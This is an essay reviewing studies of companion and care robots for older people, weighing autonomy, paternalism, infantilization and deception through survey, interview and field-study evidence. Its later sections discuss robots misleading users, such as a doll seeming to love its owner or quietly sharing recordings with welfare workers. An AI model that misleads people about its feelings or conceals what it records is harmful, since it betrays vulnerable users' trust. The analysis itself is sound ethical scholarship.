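Brianne loved Biscuit, the robot dog, because she could pick it up, drag it around and be in charge. Calvin, 71, liked that he could have its company only when he wanted it. But Biscuit differs from ElliQ in shape and voice, and it never gives advice, so comparing the two doesn't show how much shape alone matters. People might soon tire of a furry robot dog that brought up missed tablets every morning.

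Jerry, 78, worried that a device that switched the lights on and off would make him lazier. Others feared that their minds would weaken if a machine remembered things for them. Coghlan and colleagues suggest designing robots to maintain people's abilities. For example, a robot might remind someone to take their medicine only when they had forgotten, and suggest ways to remember next time.

Carmen, 82, worried instead that a visitor would find her talking to ElliQ or Vector, conclude that she was losing her mind and decide it was "time for her to move on". She was half joking, but this is a sensible reason to refuse a talking robot. Even a polite one could lead to her losing her home if it made her look incapable to the people with a say in where she lives.

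People found different things demeaning about each robot. Stephanie, 74, thought Vector was a children's toy and said she might need help, but not that kind. She liked the idea of ElliQ's practical help but thought it was ridiculous to make the machine seem human. Gwen objected that she would have to pretend with Biscuit. She had never put on a cheerful front for people and wasn't going to start with a dog that wasn't real. Some participants were offended on behalf of older people in general, as well as for themselves.

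Yet many of the 16 called Biscuit things like "beautiful" and "gorgeous", and several saw ElliQ as potentially helpful. One person could hold several of these views at once. Sarah, 66 (not the Sarah who met Ziggy), thought ElliQ would be like having somebody in the house and said she would buy a robot like it, but that she didn't want to hand control over to it yet. A questionnaire that recorded only whether she was for or against ElliQ would miss most of what she thought.

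Coghlan and colleagues conclude that the same assistant can threaten one person's autonomy and support another's, depending on how much each wants to hand over to it. This conclusion fits the relational view of autonomy. It also means nobody can tell from ElliQ's specifications alone whether it is paternalistic.

The videos probably influenced the answers. Those for ElliQ and Vector were promotional, while Biscuit appeared in a warm BBC news story showing smiling residents. Participants also saw Biscuit last, after two robots that talked, which may have made a quiet one more appealing. None of them touched or lived with a robot, and people with greater needs might have judged the reminders differently.

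### Washing, dressing and being seen

Preferences may change when the task is intimate. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, argue that a robot could sometimes protect a person's dignity better than a human carer. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Part of a person's dignity is self-respect, which depends on how they live and on how others see and treat them.
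2. Adults normally use the toilet, wash and dress alone, and have learned to think of privacy as part of doing these things decently.
3. Someone who needs help with them may therefore find another person's presence humiliating.
4. A robot is a tool and not another person, so its help would intrude less.

They conclude that engineers should develop robots for these tasks. They would leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations mostly to people, because these also provide company. They recommend a non-humanoid design for intimate care, citing research in which people felt more observed the more human-like a machine was. A face that makes a robot better company at meals could therefore make people less comfortable with it during intimate care.

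The third premise is the least certain. Some people may be embarrassed in front of a stranger but not in front of a nurse they have known for years, and others may feel more like an object when a machine handles them. Felber and colleagues acknowledge that people with dementia may feel like objects, and want users to be able to start and stop the robot themselves. They also note that washing may be the only time some residents get any human attention. A robot would then spare those residents embarrassment but leave them more alone, unless staff used the time saved to keep them company.

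In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (University of Washington, 2025), Radka, Layne and Cakmak surveyed 76 people online. Participants saw AI-generated pictures of older people getting help with eight tasks, either from a humanoid or from a machine built for that one task, such as a stairlift. No robot could do all these tasks unaided at the time, so participants could only say what they imagined they would want.

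In the first of two studies, 40 people chose between a humanoid robot and special-purpose machines. For help with dressing, 22 preferred the humanoid and 13 the special-purpose machine. For managing medicines, 13 preferred the humanoid and 23 the dispenser. Overall, 18 preferred a set of specialised machines, 15 preferred a single humanoid, and seven were happy with either. In the second study, with 36 people, the humanoid was again the most common choice for dressing, and specialised machines were again the most common choice overall.

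People in the second study chose the humanoid for help with dressing, but they also had more privacy concerns about it than about the specialised machine, so the result may not contradict Felber and colleagues' advice to avoid humanoids in intimate care. They may have chosen the humanoid because hands look useful for buttons and sleeves, and because the alternative was an unfamiliar robotic arm. If so, they were partly judging which machine could do the job, and could prefer the humanoid while still disliking having it watch them undress. One participant compared the humanoid's blank black face to a security camera, so leaving out the eyes doesn't necessarily make people feel less watched.

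People also said they would rather have a human than either kind of robot help them dress. This more directly challenges the idea that care recipients would usually prefer a machine for such tasks. It isn't decisive, because the participants were aged 18 to 74, with an average age of about 39, and most were probably imagining a need they had never had. Radka and colleagues acknowledge this. They also asked a panel of six people with disabilities at a robotics workshop, and all six said they didn't want a humanoid helping them with everyday tasks.

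The researchers told the online participants to assume that every robot had been extensively tested and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Several gave this as their reason for trusting the robots. The answers are therefore about a humanoid that works safely, which nobody can yet buy.

### After meeting the robot

A group in Poznań, Poland, has been introducing older people to TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a tablet on its chest, because a picture can't show what it is like to have a robot in the room. In *The Impact of Real-World Interaction* (2025), 100 residents of six care homes rated TIAGo from a photograph and again after a group session of 90 to 150 minutes with the robot. Half had test scores that suggested cognitive impairment, a group that many robot studies leave out.

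After participants met the robot, their average rating of how likeable it was rose from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5. Their rating of how elegantly it moved, which a photograph can't show, rose from 3.4 to 4.0. Their rating of how safe they felt rose from 3.7 to 3.9, a change too small to rule out chance, so people may come to like a robot more without feeling much safer around it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the novelty or from an enjoyable afternoon with visitors.

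The researchers call TIAGo a humanoid but note that their version had no human-like body or limbs. The residents seem to have agreed, rating it 2.0 from the photograph and 2.2 after meeting it on a scale from machine-like (1) to human-like (5). The results are therefore better evidence of how meeting a robot changes people's minds than of what they think of human-like bodies.

An earlier study by the same group compared older people with those who care for them. Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, had 48 people who attended day centres and 53 caregivers, including students finishing their training, spend an hour or more with TIAGo. Afterwards, they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two groups differed significantly on all of these:

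| Statement | Older people | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should be a companion | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| It could reduce loneliness and improve mood | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| It should accompany its owner in everyday activities | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| The older person should have control over it | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| It may tell family or caregivers about health problems | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| It should turn itself back on some time after its owner switches it off | 4.6 | 4.2 |

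The older people wanted the robot's company, and control over it, more than the staff did. A manager who relied on staff opinion might therefore underestimate how much residents would enjoy a robot and want to control it. Both groups still scored control above 4, so they differed only in degree.

The last row makes the older people's answers harder to interpret. A robot that switches itself back on limits its owner's control, yet they supported this more strongly than the caregivers did. They may have worried about forgetting to turn it on again. Or they may have been more inclined to agree with the questionnaire's statements in general, since they gave most of them higher scores. They were also twice as old as the caregivers on average, and lonelier, so receiving care may not explain the gap.

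Tobis and colleagues suggest education and training to help bring robots into care. Training could help if caregivers doubt the robot's value as a companion only because they have rarely seen it working. It would do less to resolve a disagreement about who should be in charge, because that is a question of values and the caregivers might already understand the robot well.

In the same study, people who found TIAGo more human-like were slightly more in favour of its social functions, such as easing loneliness, but no more in favour of practical ones, such as reminders and fall detection. Support for both was more closely linked to feeling safe with the robot than to seeing it as human-like. If this holds for other robots, a maker has little reason to add a human face to a machine whose main job is reminding people to take their tablets. But everyone met the same robot, so the finding reflects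 differences in their impressions and can't show what effect a different face would have had.

### Calm bodies and mixed feelings

Questionnaires also depend on what people are willing to tell a researcher. Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, added measurements that participants could less easily alter out of politeness. In Heidelberg, 35 people aged 70 or over had one conversation with an unfamiliar person and another with Navel, a 72-centimetre humanoid with large, expressive eyes. An operator in another room chose Navel's lines from a script. A contactless radar sensor measured participants' heart rate, and software classified their facial expressions from video.

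The researchers found no significant difference between the robot and the human on either measure. The software detected happy expressions for more than half of the conversation in 14 people with Navel and 13 with the human. Heart rates tended to be a little lower with the robot, which the researchers took as a sign that people were more relaxed. With 35 participants, the difference could be due to chance, and a slower heart rate might also mean the conversation was less interesting. The software also tended to mislabel people as sad or disgusted when they were concentrating on a question.

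In the questionnaire, 33 of the 35 found Navel friendly, but few wanted its attention and some didn't find it calming. Several comments help explain these mixed reactions. One person thought the robot's childish looks didn't fit its questions about adult topics such as satisfaction with life. Others mentioned a cold expression or a limited range of replies. So a robot can look friendly and still seem unsuited to the questions it asks. A short meeting can reveal this kind of mismatch, which a photograph of Navel alone could not show.

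### What a stated preference is worth

Someone who picks a robot from a photograph is mostly judging what it looks suited to do. A video also shows how the robot behaves, but in the way its makers or a journalist chose to present it. Meeting the robot adds its movement, timing and size, along with the excitement of a first visit. The same person could reasonably and sincerely prefer Pepper in a picture, ElliQ in a video, and neither after an hour with both.

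People can have a favourite form of robot without wanting one. In the Taiwanese survey, about a quarter of respondents gave below-average scores to both robots and pets as companions for later life. In New Zealand, the 15 people without a partner made only seven choices of appearance between them, so at least eight chose none of the forms on offer. A chart of favourite appearances would not show this lack of interest among people who might seem the most likely to want a companion robot.

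People's self-image also affects their answers. Phoebe, 79, one of the Australians, said she was still too active for ElliQ. Others thought such robots suited people who were older or less capable than they were. These answers could change after a fall or a bereavement, which is a good reason to ask again later. But discounting a person's refusal now because they are expected to change their mind would replace their stated opinion with a prediction of their future one, which is close to what Shiffrin means by paternalism.

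Surveys are still useful to a company deciding what to build. Their results suggest offering several forms and asking about each task separately, since someone may want a chatty robot in the kitchen but a plain machine, or a nurse, in the bathroom. Surveys are much less useful to a care home choosing on residents' behalf. If residents had the same preferences as the New Zealand respondents, and the home bought an adult-like humanoid for every room because it was the most popular form, more than half of them would get a robot they hadn't picked.

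## Childlike robots, deception, and whether refusing them is paternalistic too

Infantilization means treating an adult as a child, whether through speech, activities or objects. It is an obvious worry about robots that look like children, baby animals or toys, such as those that local governments in South Korea give to older people who live alone.

One childlike robot is the talking doll Hyodol. Gu (2026) reports in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (*7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*) that it looks like a seven-year-old and that 185 local governments use it. The company says about 14,500 are in use across the country, although Gu puts the number used by the local governments at only about 500.

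Bang Chun-ja, 78, became severely depressed after back surgery and spent hours alone staring at the ceiling, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). Her municipality gave her a Hyodol, an AI doll that she says she prefers to people. It greets her when she comes home, sings to her, reminds her to eat and take her medicines, and tells her it loves her.

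The doll doesn't obviously treat Bang as a child. Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, wanted it to depend on its user, because many older Koreans worked hard all their lives to provide for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them. One of her first scripts begins, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll also asks its owner to pat its head, hold its hand and share snacks that it can't eat. All of this puts the older person in the role of the adult. But children play with dolls too, and a visitor who sees a 78-year-old patting one may not realize that the older person is acting as the caregiver.

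### What makes a robot infantilizing

Infantilization could come from the robot's form, from how staff present it, or from onlookers. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two Canadian studies that suggest the form alone is not enough. If it were, most people who met the same childlike robot should find it demeaning. In one, 36 care-home residents with an average age of about 87 spent time with Lovot, a soft, wide-eyed robot on wheels that follows people around and responds to hugs. In the other, ten residents with dementia met Paro, the robotic seal.

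Most residents welcomed the robots and didn't report feeling infantilized. Hung and colleagues recorded three objections. Two came from women who said Lovot was for people who were "more needy" or less capable than they were, and the third came from the son of a woman who enjoyed Paro.

The two women seem to have minded what accepting a Lovot would imply about them, and may not have minded that it looked like a toy. Some of the Korean Americans in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024) reacted similarly to Hyodol. Of the 41 people who received a free doll, six gave it back within a week and 11 more after four months. Six of these 17 said it was more suitable for others, and some suggested people who were housebound or lived in the countryside. Lee and colleagues interpret this as generosity. It may well have been, but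 saying that someone else needs a present more is also a polite way to refuse it. Some of the Australians who saw videos of ElliQ, which looks like a lamp, likewise thought it suited people older or less able than themselves. So people can feel that accepting a robot means admitting decline even when it doesn't look childlike.

How staff introduce a robot probably matters a great deal. They could introduce the same Lovot with "Come and cuddle the baby" or "Would you like to see how this robot works?" Hung and colleagues advise staff to present the robots as a way to take part and make choices. A researcher or staff member was always there to help during their studies, so the low number of complaints is evidence only about robots used with that kind of help. Nobody compared different introductions. Some residents may also have kept quiet out of politeness to the people who had brought the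 robot. The paper relies on selected cases, so it can't show how common the feeling was.

### The mother, the son and the seal

The woman whose son objected was delighted to join a group that played with Paro. Her son found the activity "embarrassing" or "childish".

He could say that the home was treating an elderly woman like a toddler. His critics could reply that taking Paro away would also treat her like one, because she couldn't choose how to spend an afternoon. Both complaints could be justified, since staff might talk down to her while she enjoys herself. In that case, the staff should change how they talk, because taking Paro away would deprive her of that enjoyment without stopping the baby talk.

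"Embarrassing" also mostly describes how the son felt. If he had said that his mother had always hated soft toys, that would have been evidence about her. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, mention a case of this kind from earlier research, in which a son said his father was not the type to cuddle a soft toy.

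Such evidence is hard to weigh because everyone in the Paro study had dementia, and the mother might have been enjoying something she would once have refused. Her present pleasure seems a better guide than her earlier values when deciding whether to give her half an hour with a robotic seal, which she can push away whenever she likes. Her earlier values should count for more if the home wants to put a photograph of her hugging the seal on its website, because she would get no pleasure from the photograph and might once have hated the idea.

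The son changed his mind after talking with his siblings. Hung and colleagues present this as him recognising his mother's agency, and he probably reached the right conclusion. But they don't mention her taking part in the conversation, so her children may have decided without her that she could make the choice.

Keeping a robot from someone can be dismissive even when nobody is worried about her dignity. In one of the homes, staff ran the Paro sessions in English and invited only English speakers. Mrs Zhang, 85, spoke Mandarin, and staff assumed she wouldn't benefit, although she used to sit nearby and smile at the others. When a researcher invited her, she hugged and kissed the seal and told it about her white cat.

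### Sparrow's argument that contentment is not enough

So far, the mother's enjoyment has counted heavily in favour of the robot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks enjoyment proves much less than this. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a windowless nursing home with no human staff. Robots clean, lift, bathe and chat. The residents laugh a lot and seem happy, and nobody from outside has set foot in the building for five years. Sparrow calls this a dystopia, even if the residents are happier than they would be with stressed and sometimes rude human carers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

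1. Happiness is only one part of a good life. Strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy with morphine would be a terrible way to care for them.
2. Getting what you want isn't the whole of it either. Some desires are trivial or self-destructive, and people in bad situations learn to want less.
3. Welfare therefore includes some things that are good for people whatever they feel about them. Two of these are recognition, which means having relationships in which others value you as a particular person, and respect, which means that your aims count as much as anyone else's.
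4. Both consist of relationships between human beings. Robots have no inner life and can't be vulnerable as people are, so they can only imitate these relationships.
5. People whose only carers are robots therefore lack recognition and respect, and their lives go worse for it, even if they are content and never notice.

The first premise is hard to deny. The third is more controversial, because someone has to say what belongs on the list. Sparrow replies that people's lists overlap a good deal. But two people can agree on the list and still disagree about how much each item matters. Bang told the reporter that at her age nothing is harder than being hurt by people. She might accept that human relationships are good for her and still reasonably decide she has had enough of them.

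The fourth premise seems right about today's robots. Hyodol says "I love you" to thousands of people without singling any of them out. A Swiss family carer voiced this worry in an interview for *Informing existing technology acceptance models* (Felber, Lipworth and colleagues, 2024). She pictured an older person alone with sensors and a robot seal, physically fine and a little numb, "but in the end nobody is interested in you anymore".

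The five steps don't show that a robot takes anything away. If a woman sees her daughter on Sundays, knows the nurses by name and also has a Lovot, the Lovot gives her no recognition, but she hasn't lost any either. To reach a conclusion about her, Sparrow also needs his argument that care providers are under constant pressure to cut costs and will use robots to replace staff. He adds that robots can't solve a shortage of carers unless they do work that carers would otherwise do.

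That is plausible, and there are small signs of it. When Hung and colleagues returned to a home to collect Paro after their project, they found staff had left it with residents unsupervised. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang, has seen the doll ease depression, but she worries that families will visit less if they feel a device is taking care of things. Neither example shows how often this happens. A care home could find out by counting residents' visits and conversations before and after a robot arrives, which would be more informative than counting smiles.

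Sparrow had gone further in an earlier paper with Linda Sparrow, *In The Hands Of Machines* (2006). They argued that trying to substitute imitations for genuine social interaction is both misguided and unethical in itself. Even this stronger objection applies only to substitution, so it doesn't rule out the mother's afternoon with Paro and a group of other people.

### Who is deceiving whom

In *Granny and the robots*, Amanda and Noel Sharkey list infantilization and deception together as one of six main concerns about robot care. The two are connected because adults let children believe many things that they would be ashamed to tell other adults.

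People disagree about whether a robot such as Paro deceives anyone. Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. On their view Paro deceives nobody, since it can comfort people who know that it isn't a seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that deception can be unintentional. A robot's looks and behaviour can make it seem to have feelings, and people may then trust it more than they should.

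The Sharkeys' definition is more useful for protecting the user, because the user is equally mistaken whatever the maker intended. Intention matters more for assigning blame, but a company that sells talking dolls for people with dementia can't claim for long that it didn't expect any of them to believe the doll was alive.

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher separates three things a robot can mislead people about: the outside world, feelings or abilities it seems to have but doesn't, and abilities it has but hides. He argues that the second is not best seen as deception. On that view, Hyodol's "I love you" wouldn't be deceptive, but a doll that kept quiet about its sensors still could be. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that Hyodol can alert relatives when it detects an emergency, and the company says users consent before it shares recordings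 about topics such as sleep, mood and pain with their welfare workers. If that consent is real, the doll isn't hiding anything. But if a user has forgotten giving it, a sweet voice asking how she slept could mislead her about what the doll does, which is the kind of deception that worries Danaher more.

A human-like form could make deception worse for several reasons. People don't expect a seal to follow a conversation, so Paro's cooing suggests very little about what it understands, but a doll that says it waited all day suggests that it remembers its owner and missed her. Mistaking the robot for a living thing can also have more serious consequences. Someone who takes Paro for a real seal may try to feed it, while someone who takes Hyodol for a real child may be afraid to leave it at home. A human-like robot that gives spoken advice about medicine and food also invites a kind of trust that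 a robot seal does not.

People can feel obliged to a doll without being confused about what it is. Some of the Korean Americans felt guilty for not playing with Hyodol enough. For *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) interviewed Hyodol users in South Korea and found emotional support and greater autonomy, but also dependence, frustration and anxiety about caring for the doll in return. This complicates Kim's idea of a doll that needs its owner, because being needed can be a burden as well as a comfort.

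Users often talk about the robots as if they were people. In a Korea Herald report that Dawn carried, owners of Hyodol and similar robots called them "human" or "family" and never machines or dolls. But people also call their cats family without being confused about what a cat is. One woman who returned her Hyodol said she had adored it at first. "But it repeats the same words. Then I realize it's a robot." Her doll played recorded lines, whereas newer ones can converse using ChatGPT, so the repetition that reminded her it was a robot may be disappearing.

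### What people say they would accept

For *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed 825 American adults aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64. The survey showed them pictures of ElliQ and another talking companion. One question asked them to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be if their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. Another question asked whether a talking companion would make them feel less lonely.

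| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with a carer letting them believe it is human | 63.7% | 73.0% | 69.3% |
| Think it would probably or definitely not make them less lonely | 57.5% | 76.2% | 68.7% |

Older people were more sceptical on both questions. Still, about three in ten said they would be comfortable with the deception, so a total ban on playing along with such a belief would go against some people's stated wishes.

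Whether the deception is paternalistic depends on what the carer does, and the same question would arise with any robot that has a convincing voice. If a daughter lets her mother believe that the voice belongs to a person because the belief cheers her mother up, the daughter is the one acting paternalistically, while the robot's maker may only have made the deception easy.

None of the participants was known to have dementia. About a quarter reported memory problems, and they were no more comfortable with the deception than the others. Some people said they couldn't predict how they would feel, and 16 supposed that with dementia they wouldn't have an opinion or care. Most participants were white, well educated and used to computers. Their answers are good evidence that many people dislike the prospect of deception, but weaker evidence about what would distress them once they had dementia.

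### Can refusing a robot be paternalistic?

Suppose a social worker reads Sparrow, decides that Bang deserves human company and takes her doll away. Bang knows it's a doll, likes it and hasn't agreed to give it up. This is hard paternalism on Dworkin's definition. Shiffrin would also object, because the social worker has replaced Bang's idea of a good life with her own. If the doll was insulting because it implied that Bang was less than an adult, taking it away would be insulting for the same reason.

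Sparrow's theory of welfare leaves him open to the charge of paternalism. He holds that people's own view of their interests doesn't settle what is good for them, which is what paternalists usually think. But you can believe that someone is making a mistake without interfering. Sparrow argues about what societies should invest in and doesn't propose taking robots away from people who like them. He also gives some weight to choice, accepting that people might sensibly prefer a robot for help with washing and dressing, or one that let them stay out of a nursing home.

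Not buying robots is different from taking them away. If a council spends the money on home visits because it thinks visits do more good, it has made a budget decision and hasn't interfered with anyone. If it rejects childlike robots because councillors find it undignified for old women to have them, Shiffrin's objection starts to apply, since the council has made the women's decision for them. The dignity argument would be stronger if the council had first asked some of the women what they thought.

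An appeal to the user's choice is weaker when somebody else chose the robot. A nurse recommended Bang's doll and her municipality provided it. Bang could presumably have said no, but she didn't pick Hyodol from a range of options that included a weekly visitor. Sparrow adds that designers build into a robot their own ideas about which activities and goals matter, and that well-funded engineers and officials have far more influence over this than isolated older people. Kim partly addressed this by interviewing older people for years, but she still decided how to interpret what they said.

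Relatives choose too, and they may not share the critics' worries. Bradwell and colleagues surveyed 67 visitors to a science exhibition, with an average age of 28, after they had handled Paro, a robotic cat and dog, and a toy dinosaur called Pleo. Most had older relatives. When an open question asked about ethical concerns, 40 of them (60%) said they had none, and 39 (58%) would have bought a robot for an older relative. The visitors then rated a list of concerns from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern):

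| Concern | People who raised it unprompted | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access for poorer people | 0 | 4.72 |
| Using robots for carers' convenience | 0 | 3.98 |
| Infantilizing | 1 | 3.45 |
| Deception | 4 | 3.44 |
| Less human contact | 7 | 3.06 |
| Injury or harm | 2 | 2.38 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2.17 |

The order of concerns depended on how visitors were asked. Human contact came up most often unprompted but came fifth when they were given a list, while unequal access went from no mentions to first. Many visitors probably hadn't thought about these issues before, so "no concerns" may mean only that none came to mind. They had also chosen to attend an exhibition about technology and relationships, and the robots resembled animals, so the survey can't show what they would have thought of a talking childlike robot.

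Bradwell and colleagues conclude that ethicists' concerns are unlikely to stop people from using companion robots. That prediction seems right for buyers, but a grandson's opinion that a robotic cat isn't infantilizing doesn't show that his grandmother will agree. One visitor gave a better reason for not buying one: "They can decide themselves."

Sparrow thinks that adaptive preferences, in which people learn to want less, could explain much of older people's contentment with robots. If governments fund robots instead of better pay for carers, older people may have to choose between a robot and nobody. They will take the robot and may be happy with it, but their happiness would be a poor excuse for never having offered them anything else.

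The Korean American study fits this worry. Of the 24 people who kept their Hyodol, 13 were in touch with their adult children no more than once every six months. None of the 11 who returned it after four months had so little contact. Nine of those who kept it had a diagnosis of depression, compared with none of those who returned it. The people who kept the doll may have settled for it because they had so little else, or they may have got more out of it because they needed it more. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody offered the participants regular human company as an alternative.

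Even if Bang's preference is adaptive, that is a reason to give her more options, not to remove the one she has. Taking away her doll won't bring back her daughter, who lives far away and is ill herself. Critics who assume that every contented user has learned to want too little have also stopped listening to users, which undermines the respect they mean to defend. One fair test would be to offer someone like Bang regular visits for a few months, let her keep the doll, and then ask what she wants.

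The argument that refusing someone a robot is paternalistic assumes that the person is competent to decide, but many people who receive childlike robots have dementia. Someone with dementia may be able to decide whether to hold a Lovot but not be able to weigh up what it records. Hung and colleagues want staff to keep checking that the person agrees, partly by reading gestures. They describe Mr Lee, who has advanced dementia and no family to sign for him. A care assistant noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others used the robot, and argued for including him. During his sessions, staff looked for signs that he wanted to stop, such as turning away.

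This seems better than excluding him because he can't sign a form. Excluding him would protect him from very little and keep him from something he apparently liked. But gestures are easy to misread, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge, and people who hope a robot will help may take any smile as agreement.

Gestures also can't show agreement to deception. Mr Lee can show that he likes the robot, but if he thinks it is alive, his smile doesn't mean he accepts being wrong about that. People can only agree to be deceived beforehand, while they still understand what that means. Berridge and colleagues' question could easily be added to planning for dementia, with separate answers for having a robot at all and for letting a mistaken belief stand. Someone who had accepted the robot but refused the deception could still have her Lovot, and staff would know to answer truthfully if she asked whether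 it was alive.

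## What happens when older people live with a robot, and who controls it

Living with a robot shows people things a video can't, such as what it is like when the robot interrupts dinner, makes a noise on its charger all evening or has to be explained to visitors. In *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies in which people used a robot in their own home or in supported housing. They left out laboratory studies and studies that only asked for opinions.

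### Thirty-nine studies in people's homes

In 37 of the studies, most participants were aged 50 or over, and on average two thirds were women. Nearly all the studies took place in rich countries, and most had fewer than 20 participants. Some lasted two days and one lasted four years, but only a few ran longer than three months.

Twenty studies used robots with a human-inspired shape and 13 used animal-like ones. The human-inspired robots range from the doll Hyodol, which the four-year study used, to Pepper, but none of the models the reviewers could identify looks nearly as realistic as Nadine. So there is evidence from homes about stylised and childlike robots, but hardly any about living with a realistic adult-like one.

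The reviewers listed what had helped people use the robots and what had got in the way. A study can count in both columns.

| Factor | Studies where it helped | Studies where it got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, or the lack of it | 36 | 9 |
| Likening the robot to a person or animal | 27 | 14 |
| The robot's appearance | 15 | 7 |
| Influence of family, friends and carers | 11 | 6 |
| Control over the robot, or the lack of it | 6 | 2 |
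| Reliability, or the lack of it | 5 | 23 |

These figures count the studies that mention each factor, so they don't measure how strong its effect was. The 23 studies that mention malfunctions, speech errors and navigation trouble are still relevant to paternalism, because a robot that mishears "no" will carry on against its owner's wishes, even if its designers meant it to respect them.

The robot's human-likeness helped people become attached to it, but also led them to expect more than it could do or made them uneasy.

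The row about family and friends includes nudges from relatives, because the reviewers counted as a help anything that got people to use the robot. A woman who uses her robot because her daughter keeps asking about it counts in the robot's favour as much as one who enjoys it. In seven studies, carers or researchers encouraged or told people to use the robot. Some participants also felt obliged to use it because they were in a study.

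Autonomy hardly appears in the studies. The closest topic is control over the robot, which is narrower, because someone can fully control a robot and still have no say in who hears about her health. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues note that the studies rarely discussed ethics beyond mentioning the uncanny valley. Researchers have learned a fair amount about whether people use these robots, but much less about whether using them gives people more freedom.

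### Living with Misty

In a larger study, *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) asked directly about control. The 90 participants were 32 older people who needed care and their relatives and professional carers. Three of the 32 only discussed the robot in a focus group. The rest kept it for six weeks in Italy and for two weeks in Switzerland and the Netherlands.

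The robot, Misty, sits on a table and has eyes on a screen, a head that tilts and arms that move. Relatives and professionals typed reminders and suggestions into an app, and Misty said them aloud. The older person answered on a tablet, and the answers appeared in the carers' app. Misty spoke at least three times a day, about meals, with no upper limit.

The older people could change the volume, speed and gender of the voice and put the whole system to sleep, but they couldn't enter a reminder or an appointment themselves.

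Most of the older people found the robot's reminders useful, but they generally denied that the robot influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that it influenced them ranged from 1.8 in Switzerland to 3.6 among the Dutch. Yet they said they always did what it reminded them to do.

Hofstede and colleagues suggest that the participants may have overestimated their abilities, and that carers may be better judges of what participants need. One Dutch participant gave a simpler explanation: "it was always already in my head to do so". A reminder can't persuade someone to do what they already plan to do. The difference matters because a researcher who treats "I don't need this" as overconfidence has a reason to ignore it. The team acknowledges that its data can't show whether people misjudged themselves or whether the study had recruited people who didn't need the robot.

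Many participants felt in control, partly because of the sleep mode. Others didn't, because they struggled with the tablet or couldn't set their own appointments. One woman had to take her medicine at a time that depended on when she finished dinner, and the system couldn't adjust to changes in the time.

Some were ashamed of having the robot at home because it showed that they needed care. Carmen had worried about this after watching a video of ElliQ.

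The Dutch participants spent one week with Misty and one with Lizz, a character on a tablet that did much the same things. Because the reminders stayed similar while the body changed, this is close to the comparison that many picture studies lack. People noticed no real difference in the messages. One said Misty felt more present, while a carer thought Lizz was probably less embarrassing because it was less noticeable. Average agreement that the robot "has an influence on me" was 3.6 for Misty and 2.5 for Lizz. That hints that a body makes a reminder more influential, though influence isn't the same as pressure. There were also only 13 older Dutch participants, their answers varied widely and some data were missing.

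One man disliked Misty's large eyes at first, especially when he was in a low mood and wanted to avoid eye contact. He later came to like the robot and said he had just needed to get used to it. If he had met Misty only for twenty minutes on a bad day, researchers would have recorded that he disliked robots with faces.

### When the user has a cognitive impairment

*Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies that included 284 older people with dementia or milder impairment. Some studies suggested that robots gave people more control by helping them remember things, manage tasks and stay in touch with others. Other research raised the worry that a robot could impose outside control and narrow their choices. Several participants had only imagined a robot or met one briefly, so not all of the evidence comes from use.

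In one study that did examine use, about 80% of people with dementia used a robotic pet, but 35% of carers had to remind them to. If carers have to prompt people to pick up a device meant to comfort them, it may be helping the carers as much as the people with dementia.

In one study, 24 of 29 participants strongly preferred to keep control over the technology, and only five chose a virtual companion over options such as sensors or location tracking. These figures reflect stated preferences rather than what happened in anyone's home.

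When researchers studied couples or other pairs, people with dementia sometimes deferred to their care partner about whether a robot was appropriate. In a different study, only 20% of people with dementia valued their carer's opinion of the robot, while 79% of carers gave priority to the opinion of the person they cared for. Both findings can be true, because people often go along with opinions they don't value. Agreement given in front of a carer is therefore weak evidence of what the person wants, and it would be worth asking again when the carer is out.

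According to Sirizi and colleagues, people tend to see a robot as unnecessary if it arrives early in the illness, and often reject it if it arrives late. A clear advantage of starting early is that the person can still say how she wants the robot to treat her later. But families could also use this advantage to justify installing a robot she has good reason to think she doesn't need yet.

### "Do you want to exercise now?"

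Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and also has dementia. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They couldn't find enough home carers. After their second service dog died, Brenda wrote to a robotics professor at the nearby university to ask about robotic dogs.

They got Robbie, a wheeled robot with googly eyes on a screen. According to a May 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, it comes to find Brian several times a day. "Do you want to exercise now?" it asks, and tells him to answer yes or no. When he says yes, an exercise video replaces the face on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

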